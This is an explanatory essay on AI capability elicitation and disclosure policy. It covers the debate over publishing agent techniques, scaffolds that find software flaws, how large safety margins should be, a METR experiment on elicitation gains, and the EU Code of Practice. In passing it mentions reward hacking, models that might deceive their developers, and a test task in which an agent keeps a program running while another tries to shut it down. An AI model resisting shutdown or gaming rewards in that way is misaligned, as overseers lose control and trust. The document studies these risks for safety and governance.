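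Anthropic has widened defenders' access to its tools and models. In May it began giving qualifying customers the scaffold that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. The scaffold maps a program, sends copies of the model to search it, and sorts the results. Cisco, one of the partners, published a specification for a similar system that anyone can build. By the autumn, security teams could apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's newest models. These measures speed up the search for flaws, but volunteer maintainers already have more reports than they can handle and mainly need help checking them and writing fixes.

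## Publish, withhold or leave a margin

If someone invents a scaffold that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them, publishing it gives attackers and defenders the same tool. Keeping it secret means testers go on underestimating existing models, and someone else may find it anyway. Developers can also prepare before such a discovery by releasing only models that would stay safe if they turned out to be more capable than the tests showed. Each policy has supporters among people who worry about the same catastrophe.

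### Christiano's case for sharing

In July 2023, Christiano defended openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). He had helped set up ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR, and the team had asked him to explain publicly how much he thought it should publish. He supported publishing test tasks, results and frank descriptions of what agents do well and badly. (An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it take actions, such as running commands.) He would also publish details of agent design that slightly improved on the state of the art, if they were hard to separate from the test results. He was therefore mainly defending the publication of what models can do, rather than of new techniques.

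Christiano's argument about techniques starts with underinvestment in them. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agent design mattered a great deal, a small additional investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. He called this unused potential "dry tinder". Once agents became profitable, investment would rise sharply and developers would quickly make all the easy improvements. Finding some of these improvements earlier would leave fewer to be made in that short period.

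He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, because later developers would have fewer easy improvements left to make. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day. He also thought a day later on would be worth more than a day now, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would pay more attention. For technical safety research, he guessed that a later day is about twice as valuable.

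If *r* is the share of a day returned and *v* is the value of a later day relative to one now, the net benefit of accelerating by a day is *rv* − 1. With Christiano's central guesses of *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, this is 0, so the acceleration has no net effect. With the same *v*, the benefit is 0.8 of a present day if 0.9 of a day is returned, and the loss is a full present day if nothing is returned. Christiano therefore said he was ambivalent about better agents. He said he would hesitate to speed them up deliberately for the sake of safety, and he strongly discouraged others from trying, because plenty of people were already looking for such improvements.

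Christiano was much more confident about sharing information on capabilities. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing it are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes, even without any special focus on agents. Developers who underestimate their own models take too few precautions, and governments are more likely to act on clear evidence of danger. Publication also informs outsiders more than it helps the people building the models, who already have a good idea of what the models can do. The ratio isn't based on data, and Christiano said that the benefit was hard to quantify.

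Researchers can, to some extent, publish results without their methods. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that August, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more. Publishing only a result can still do harm, because rivals learn that something works. They could learn this from OpenAI's announcement of o1, even though it didn't give the training recipe.

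### What reinforcement learning changed

Christiano was optimistic partly because the agents people built in 2023 worked one step at a time in ordinary language, so a person could read and judge each step. A better scaffold also let a weaker model reach the same level of ability, and he expected weaker models to be less likely to deceive their developers. He thought such agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

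Christiano limited this claim, writing that progress on such agents would have at best marginal relevance for systems optimised end to end, where training adjusts the whole process to produce good results. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning has since moved the leading models in that direction. R1-Zero's reasoning, for instance, became hard to read, and OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from customers. People still build scaffolds whose parts exchange ordinary text, such as the Olympiad system with its written bug reports, but the model inside may have learned to reason in ways that nobody designed. This part of Christiano's case is therefore weaker for today's agents than for those of 2023.

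The argument about dry tinder doesn't depend on agents working in readable steps. Christiano said he would feel ambivalent about speeding up agents even if they had no bearing on safety. But the argument does depend on the area being neglected. Speeding up everything by one day brings the future one day closer, so the average return over all kinds of progress is zero. In his view, neglected areas return more than this and well-funded ones less. Agent design has since become a large business, with companies training models for it and selling them in products such as Claude Code and Codex, so the same improvement would probably return less time now than in 2023.

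How much improvement is still available seems to vary by field. METR found that commercial scaffolds did about as well as simple loops on its tasks, as one would expect if developers had already made the easy improvements there. On hacking exercises, however, small teams were still getting very large gains at the end of 2024.

### The case for withholding

Five months before Christiano's essay, the AI safety company Conjecture had argued against this way of thinking in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It was addressed to readers who see a more than 10 percent chance that AGI with the wrong goals leads to catastrophe. Conjecture argued that these readers should see speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad, and should make an exception only for overwhelming reasons.

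One common excuse for publishing is that others would soon make the same discovery. Conjecture replied that this assumes an efficient market in ideas. It said that few researchers worked at the leading edge, and that an idea that seems obvious to one person may not occur to anyone else for years. If every safety researcher used the excuse, each might speed up AI progress only a little, but the effects would add up.

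Christiano offers the other excuse, that using up an overhang early avoids a later surprise. Conjecture saw no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Showing people how to get more out of today's models makes AI more capable now. Nobody can tell in advance which techniques are safe with which models. A technique that is harmless with GPT-3 might be dangerous with GPT-4, and once developers know it, they will build it into every later model. This happened with step-by-step prompting, which began as a forum trick and became a stage of training.

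*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* also argued that small gains matter more when they come early, because progress compounds. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow from exponential growth. Suppose capability at time *t* is C₀eᵏᵗ and a discovery multiplies it by *m*. From then on, capability follows the same path, but ln(*m*)/*k* earlier. If capability doubles every six months, a discovery that raises it by 20 percent brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether somebody makes the discovery this year or made it five years ago.

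Conjecture answered that the graph was only a reminder that compounding exists. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 percent a year to more than $12 billion after ten years. The reader was not persuaded, because one can still ask how long everyone else would have needed to make the same progress. An early discovery does more damage than bringing progress forward by that much time only if it also raises the rate of growth, for instance by attracting investors who would otherwise never have invested. That is possible, but the essay does not estimate it.

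Another commenter proposed a more useful test. Using up an overhang early is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly have used it up anyway and doing so sooner brings no additional investment or insight. If using it up is the only step left before AGI, doing so is plainly bad. Christiano had written that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the most important thing by far would be to notice this and slow down progress beyond GPT-4. The two positions are compatible when a tester can convince governments and developers that an overhang exists without publishing the method that exploits it.

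### Did a slow-spreading technique buy time?

Conjecture's main example was step-by-step prompting, which players of AI Dungeon found in 2020 but which became widely known only in 2022. Conjecture claimed that this delay "drastically slowed down progress", because developers began to train models on written steps only after the technique was public.

Christiano replied in the discussion that the delay had almost no effect on how soon powerful AI would arrive. He argued that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try having it write out the steps, and that the technique became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* he added that several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. He thought the technique spread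 slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it didn't work very well yet. Conjecture answered that Google had used the technique with PaLM, and that more impressive models bring in customers and investment sooner.

Later experiments support each side in part. The technique worked to some extent on the GPT-3 weights of 2020, but it did little or nothing for the small models that most people could run. Most researchers learned of the technique late, but nobody has shown that AI as a whole would have advanced faster if they had known sooner.

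The example is also a poor model for a policy of withholding, because players had posted the trick on public forums, where most researchers overlooked it. Withholding a method on purpose is harder. OpenAI announced o1's results but kept the method to itself, and DeepSeek needed about four months to match them, which suggests how long such a delay can last. A delay also helps only if people use it to prepare. Between 2020 and 2022, most of those who measured GPT-3 did not know what it could do, so they had no reason to prepare.

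### When publication helps defenders more

Christiano and Conjecture were arguing mostly about the pace of AI. For deliberate misuse, it matters more whether a publication helps the people who want to do harm or the people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe studied this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), after OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2 for fear that people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Several critics of the delay pointed to computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after warning the maker, because secrecy protects nobody for long and publicity gets flaws fixed.

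Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this custom depends on particular facts about software. The maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw without help. Many misuses of AI are different. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than with software flaws. They did not consider the other benefits of open research, which may still outweigh the harm.

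They also wrote that a publication most helps people of intermediate skill, whom they place in a "Goldilocks zone". People with very little skill can't use the idea, and the most skilled would have found it themselves. The form of the publication shifts this zone. A paper that explains an idea mainly helps capable groups, while working code helps people who could not have written it.

Elicitation techniques differ widely in how many people can use them once they are public. Almost anyone can use the prompt "Let's think step by step". NVIDIA's Olympiad system is also public, but a full run needs hundreds of advanced chips. A ready-made scaffold for breaking into computers would be closer to the prompt. It would most help people who can follow installation instructions but could not have designed it themselves.

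Defenders still have the best prospects in software security, but the backlog from Project Glasswing shows that flaws often aren't repaired quickly. While volunteers work through the backlog, an attacker with the same scaffold can look for the same flaws. The scaffold's inventor can improve defenders' odds by giving it to maintainers first and helping them write repairs. There is no comparable remedy for a scaffold that makes a model better at fraud.

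Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, which is similar to Conjecture's point that accelerations add up. This advice suits a group with shared rules, such as a few large laboratories, but it protects less against discoveries like the one in 2020, which was made by people playing a game.

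### Measuring how large a margin should be

A developer can leave a safety margin, without anyone having to keep a secret, by setting its limit for dangerous ability below the level at which serious harm becomes possible. In the earlier example of three companies, that level was 10 and a shared technique added 3 points to every model. A developer who expected such a gain would set the limit at 7. Of the models that scored 9, 8 and 6, only the last could go on sale without additional protection, and it would still be below 10 after the technique had spread. If the technique added 5 points, that model would reach 11, so the margin would be too small.

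It is hard to estimate how large a margin to leave. In 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, published an experiment on how much a modest further effort could add to a model's abilities. METR had proposed in its testing protocol that developers leave a margin for such gains, which could come from the developer's own work before the next round of tests, or from reckless or malicious outsiders, particularly if somebody stole the weights.

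The team gave agents 195 moderately difficult tasks: repairing faulty servers, building small web services, answering hard science questions with the help of the web, and keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. It had not used any of these tasks while developing the agents. The team used four scaffolds, which represented about a year of its work. The simplest let the model do little more than run commands. The most elaborate added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At every step, it had the model propose eight actions and carried out the one rated highest by a second model, which the team had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

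| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training | Simplest | 5% (± 2) |
| June 2023 release | Simplest | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38% (± 6) |

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a product that follows instructions. By the team's unrounded figures, OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, and replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold added about as much. The team's own improvements added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. ARC Evals concluded, with reservations, that it is important to test models after proper post-training, and that making them dramatically more capable afterwards is not easy.

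The uncertainty matters more than the central figure when setting a margin. If the errors in the two GPT-4 scores were independent, the gain from the scaffold could be anywhere between about zero and 16 points, and a cautious developer would have to plan for the upper end. The researchers listed reasons why the true gain might be even larger. They could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service, they left out many obvious techniques, and few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, where companies may have made fewer of the easy improvements already. However, they had also chosen tasks whose difficulty separates such agents well, which tends to exaggerate differences.

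Evidence from hacking exercises, where the Palisade team's scaffold raised GPT-4o's success rate by 42 points, suggests that a margin of 8 points would often be far too small. The two figures differ partly because the simplest scaffold in the 2024 experiment was already good. It clearly beat versions of two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and ReAct, running on the same model. A developer who tested with a poor scaffold needs a much larger margin than one who tested with a good one.

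A margin also has to cover future gains. Researchers working with SaferAI, a group that develops methods for assessing AI risk, tried to forecast these by looking for a trend over time in the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year new techniques made a fixed model equivalent to one trained with three times as much compute. A developer who tests again after six months would need a margin of about 1.7 times the compute. If nobody could withdraw the model for four years, the margin would have to be 81 times the compute.

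The group made only very rough estimates, which it said involved a good deal of guesswork. Its main finding was that the existing data are insufficient. The illustration, for instance, multiplies gains from year to year, but Davidson and colleagues thought that gains from several techniques probably don't multiply. The group wanted experiments on how techniques combine, and tests of dangerous abilities themselves rather than a general measure such as compute.

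### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed rules on this. Developers of the most capable models can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may also show this in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order a recall were to follow a year later.

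Signatories have to test with elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that these methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Its examples are scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and additional computing per answer. A developer would fall short of this standard if it tested a model for dangerous abilities without the memory features it sells to customers.

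The same comparison shows that such adjustments already happen. One developer's reports describe cyber tests with flexible token limits. They also describe tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in which the model is counted as successful if any of five attempts succeeds. Five attempts may be too few when an attacker can easily try again after failing. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts has a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but a 92 percent chance in 50.

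The code also requires a margin but doesn't set its size. Each signatory defines levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and decides whether the risk is acceptable after allowing for uncertainty. The things the European Commission says to allow for include incomplete elicitation and capability improvements after the assessment. The developer has to justify its margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer could name a concrete condition, such as a public scaffold that raises the model's score on a given hacking test above a stated figure, but the code doesn't require this much precision.

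The rules on repeat testing depend on what has changed.

| After release | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| The developer plans a change that undermines its safety case, such as further training or new tools | Complete a full new assessment before offering the change |
| Outside developments, such as much better test methods, undermine the safety case | Update the report and assessment within a reasonable time |
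| Neither has happened, but the model is among the developer's most capable | Send an updated report every six months, with exceptions |

An outsider's scaffold would probably belong in the second row. The code lists better evaluation methods and changes in how people use a model among the grounds for an update, so a developer could not avoid one just by pointing out that the weights have not changed. For the third row, one exception covers models whose abilities have not changed. Another covers a model that a developer considers no riskier than an older reference model, partly because it scores no higher on quick benchmarks. This comparison could miss a technique that helps only the new model, unless the developer uses it in the benchmark runs.

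The developer first has to hear about the technique. The European Commission suggests monitoring a released model by watching public forums and code repositories, paying for reports of problems, and setting up public leaderboards, among other methods. Somebody who did this in the summer of 2020 would have come across the players' arithmetic prompts. The regulator may be less well placed to hear about new techniques. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the latest developments in AI, and recommended a special unit to do it.

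Companies also have their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared eight developers and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five versions dated from between April and September 2025. It listed none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which have all released open-weight models, where a margin before release matters most. A company writes its own framework and can revise it, whereas signatories of the EU code answer to a regulator on common terms.

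### Once the weights are public

If a company can still restrict or withdraw a model, the margin only has to last until the next test. A new test of an open-weight model can still reveal the danger, but the developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Under the EU code, the duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. This is reasonable, since there is nothing left to steal, but it means most of the protection has to come before release.

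The margin need not cover every future technique, because attackers will normally use the best model they can get. An old open-weight model adds little danger once a stronger one is available for download. For a similar reason, the European Commission exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than some model that anyone can already download. As long as open-weight models keep improving quickly, the margin may need to cover only a year or two of new techniques.

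This reasoning becomes risky when every developer uses it. Each can truthfully say that its new model is only slightly more capable than one already in circulation, and leave no margin. The models that anyone can download then gradually reach a dangerous level, although no single release made much difference. Following Shevlane and Dafoe's advice, a developer should ask what would happen if all the others released their weights on the same grounds.

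A developer could also offer the model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights. The European Commission gives such a delay as an example of a safety measure. Outsiders could use the time to look for better prompts and scaffolds while the developer can still respond. Past cases suggest they would find many. Players discovered step-by-step prompting within weeks of getting access to GPT-3, and Yang and Huang matched the companies' Olympiad score in less than two weeks.

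A delay would not reveal everything. Customers of a hosted service can't fine-tune a model as freely as people who have its weights. Some techniques also arrive much later. Majority voting over written solutions appeared almost two years after GPT-3, and it raised PaLM's score on school mathematics well above what step-by-step prompting alone had achieved. A developer who had hosted a model for six months in 2020 before releasing its weights would have had to leave a margin for that gain without knowing what it would be.
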